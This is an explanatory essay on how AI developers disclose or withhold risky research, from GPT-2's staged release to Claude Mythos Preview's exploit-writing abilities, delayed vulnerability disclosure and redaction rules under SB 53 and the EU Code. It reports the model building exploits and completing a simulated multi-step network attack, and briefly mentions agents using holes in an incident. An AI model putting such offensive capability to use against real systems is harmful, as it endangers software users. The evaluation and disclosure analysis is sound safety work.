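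In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the "staged release" that followed, in which OpenAI released larger and larger versions and studied the risks and benefits in between. The small version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full size, in November.

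The reaction split by profession, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, though they didn't think this model was especially risky.

Before the last release, OpenAI consulted four research institutions. It said in August that they were studying both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University looked at whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. OpenAI said their findings could change its release plans, so this was consultation in the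 strict sense, though only with partners it had chosen.

Cornell's survey affected OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The larger increase came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August. Middlebury showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI released the full model anyway because it had found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months.

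Nobody can tell from this whether the delay prevented harm or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. But OpenAI's secret lasted as long as it did partly because OpenAI had discussed its reasons openly and persuaded others to cooperate. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large, yet nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen to hold back their own large models. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replica in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers.

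The delay also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that staged release makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model properly. It also delays benefits. Once the model was out, a doctor from Imperial College London took just 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts.

OpenAI didn't release the next model in the series, GPT-3, at all, and instead sold access to it through a paid interface. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) recounts this decision and warns that norms against releasing models may concentrate know-how. A precaution that OpenAI had introduced as temporary had become part of a business model. Companies that restrict a model for safety should therefore publish the conditions under which they would lift the restriction.

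### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had not specifically trained the model to hack, but the model could find unknown software flaws and write exploits, which are working ways to use those flaws in an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

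Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published a lot about it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

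Anthropic published its method for finding security flaws. It put a program in an isolated environment, essentially asked the model to find a flaw in it, and had another copy of the model check the result. Hiding such a simple instruction would have protected nobody. The danger came from the model itself and the flaws it had found. More than 99% of those flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details of the unpatched ones.

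Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix important software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Selecting organisations this way was a sensible way to choose defenders, but it left most of the people who might have questioned Anthropic's claims without access.

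The British government's AI Security Institute did get to test the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

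Sceptics without access were less satisfied. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was just saying "trust us" about flaws whose details it wouldn't release.

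In the same month, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The review also cleared up a dispute about whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

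Epoch AI couldn't establish how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given companies a huge budget to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

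Anthropic could have published most of the missing evidence safely. It could have run Opus 4.6 and Mythos on the same software with the same budget and reported how many confirmed flaws each one found. It had already disclosed that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Publishing such totals would have addressed much of the sceptics' complaint without identifying any unpatched programs.

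### How long secrecy holds rivals back

By 14 May, five weeks after Mythos was announced, third-party testing suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI's review put the ordinary GPT-5.5 well behind Mythos at exploits, so OpenAI may still have been slightly behind, but the gap was a matter of months.

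For public safety, the lead over the best open-weight models may matter more, because anyone can download those models and nobody can withdraw them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka found from general benchmark scores in December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger.

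These figures suggest an upper limit on how much secrecy delays followers. If open-weight developers are seven months behind while the leaders keep their methods secret, and would at best draw level if the leaders published them, then secrecy delays them by at most seven months. The true delay is probably shorter, because followers also have less computing power and might be behind even if they knew the leaders' methods.

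A few months can still help if defenders use them. The serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average, so even a short delay gives maintainers time to fix a flaw they know about. But a head start is a poor justification for permanent secrecy. If rivals will probably reach the same point within a year, a company needs some other reason to keep a safety-relevant finding private for three years.

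### Publishing the details later

Software researchers already have a system for keeping secrets temporarily. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and usually publishes the details after 90 days. If a patch is ready sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it. Without the deadline, maintainers would have less reason to fix the flaw quickly.

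Anthropic followed this practice with Mythos and added a way for outsiders to check its honesty. For some unpublished flaws, it posted a hash, a short code calculated from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hadn't altered the text. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. If it missed the deadline, people would notice that a hash had no matching document. A match proves that Anthropic had written its account by April, but not that the flaw was serious.

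Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 22 May that it had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Most were still within the 90 days, but some overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Progress remained slow over the summer. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. The company had 26,153 findings of all severities, and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Even at the pace implied by the higher figure, fixing every finding would take about 26 years. However, many will turn out to be false alarms or trivial, and the pace may improve. Garrity's employer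 sells vulnerability data, but he used Anthropic's published numbers.

His check also shows why delayed disclosure is better than none. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this disagreement if Anthropic had kept everything private. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people are finding the same flaws, attackers may be too, and a long delay protects users less than it seems to.

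A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old and new code. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits. As more people get such models, the 45 days after a patch will become more dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed it, whether or not the finder has published an explanation.

A company can disclose some parts of its safety strategy after a delay. It can describe a way around its filters once it has fixed them, and publish the transcripts of an incident once it has closed the holes the agents used. It can also share training insights later, since they lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up. But no equivalent fix can protect people against a new pathogen, so instructions for making one remain dangerous and should stay secret.

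Delaying publication also defeats the purpose of consultation if critics need the withheld information before a decision. Critics who learn in December why a company restarted a training run in August can't influence the restart. The company has to publish its rules and main test results before it decides, but it can publish the technical details later. It could set a date for publishing each redacted passage, and postpone it only if an outside reviewer agreed that the passage was still dangerous. If it also posted a hash of the full document with the redacted version, readers could later confirm that they were seeing the original.

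### What the law lets companies remove

California and the European Union both allow companies to withhold hazardous details, but they handle the public's suspicion differently.

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. A company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy permits, which should help readers tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

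But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A company that leaves an awkward detail out of a summary probably hasn't redacted anything, so it wouldn't have to explain the omission. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a company can leave out.

The European Union relies more on its regulator. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for companies to publish summarised frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure on publication does not require them to mark or explain what they remove. But they must send the European Commission's AI Office their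 complete, unredacted frameworks within five business days of finalising them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The office can also get detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards on request.

The public version can leave out important information. The Code requires a company's framework to estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses as the public summary the Code calls for, contains no such forecast. Rivals can learn something about a company's progress from a forecast, but it is also one of the things critics most want, because it shows how long everyone has to prepare. Publishing a rough range of dates would meet much of that need and reveal little to rivals.

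The Code also applies a form of delayed disclosure to the findings of good-faith outside testers. Companies may not retaliate against testers who publish responsibly, and can normally ask them to wait no more than 30 business days. A longer delay requires a reason connected with systemic risk. Companies must therefore justify any longer secrecy, which is a better default than a contract that forbids publication until the company approves.

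### When the government keeps its tests secret too

Companies can meet some demands for openness by showing sensitive material to a government instead of publishing it. This works only if the public can tell what the government is checking.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing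 to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Government secrecy of this kind makes company secrecy harder to challenge. Suppose a company redacts its cybersecurity results and tells readers that federal testers have seen them. Readers don't know what the testers looked for or what counts as a failure. If the government then delays the model's release, readers also can't tell whether officials found a danger or were punishing a company they disliked. Anthropic's conflict with the administration makes that a realistic worry.

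California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries and reports of serious incidents from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on incidents, combined so that nobody can identify a company. After July's break-in, the internal-use summaries are among the documents critics would most like to see.

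Governments have good reasons to keep parts of their testing secret. Some tests rely on classified knowledge, particularly about nuclear weapons, and companies could train their models to pass any test they had seen in advance. But the British institute published Mythos's scores, a general description of its tests and an explanation of what the tests couldn't show, without releasing the tests. The US government could do the same, and could also publish who conducts its reviews, how long they may take, what a developer must do if its model fails, and how many models have failed.
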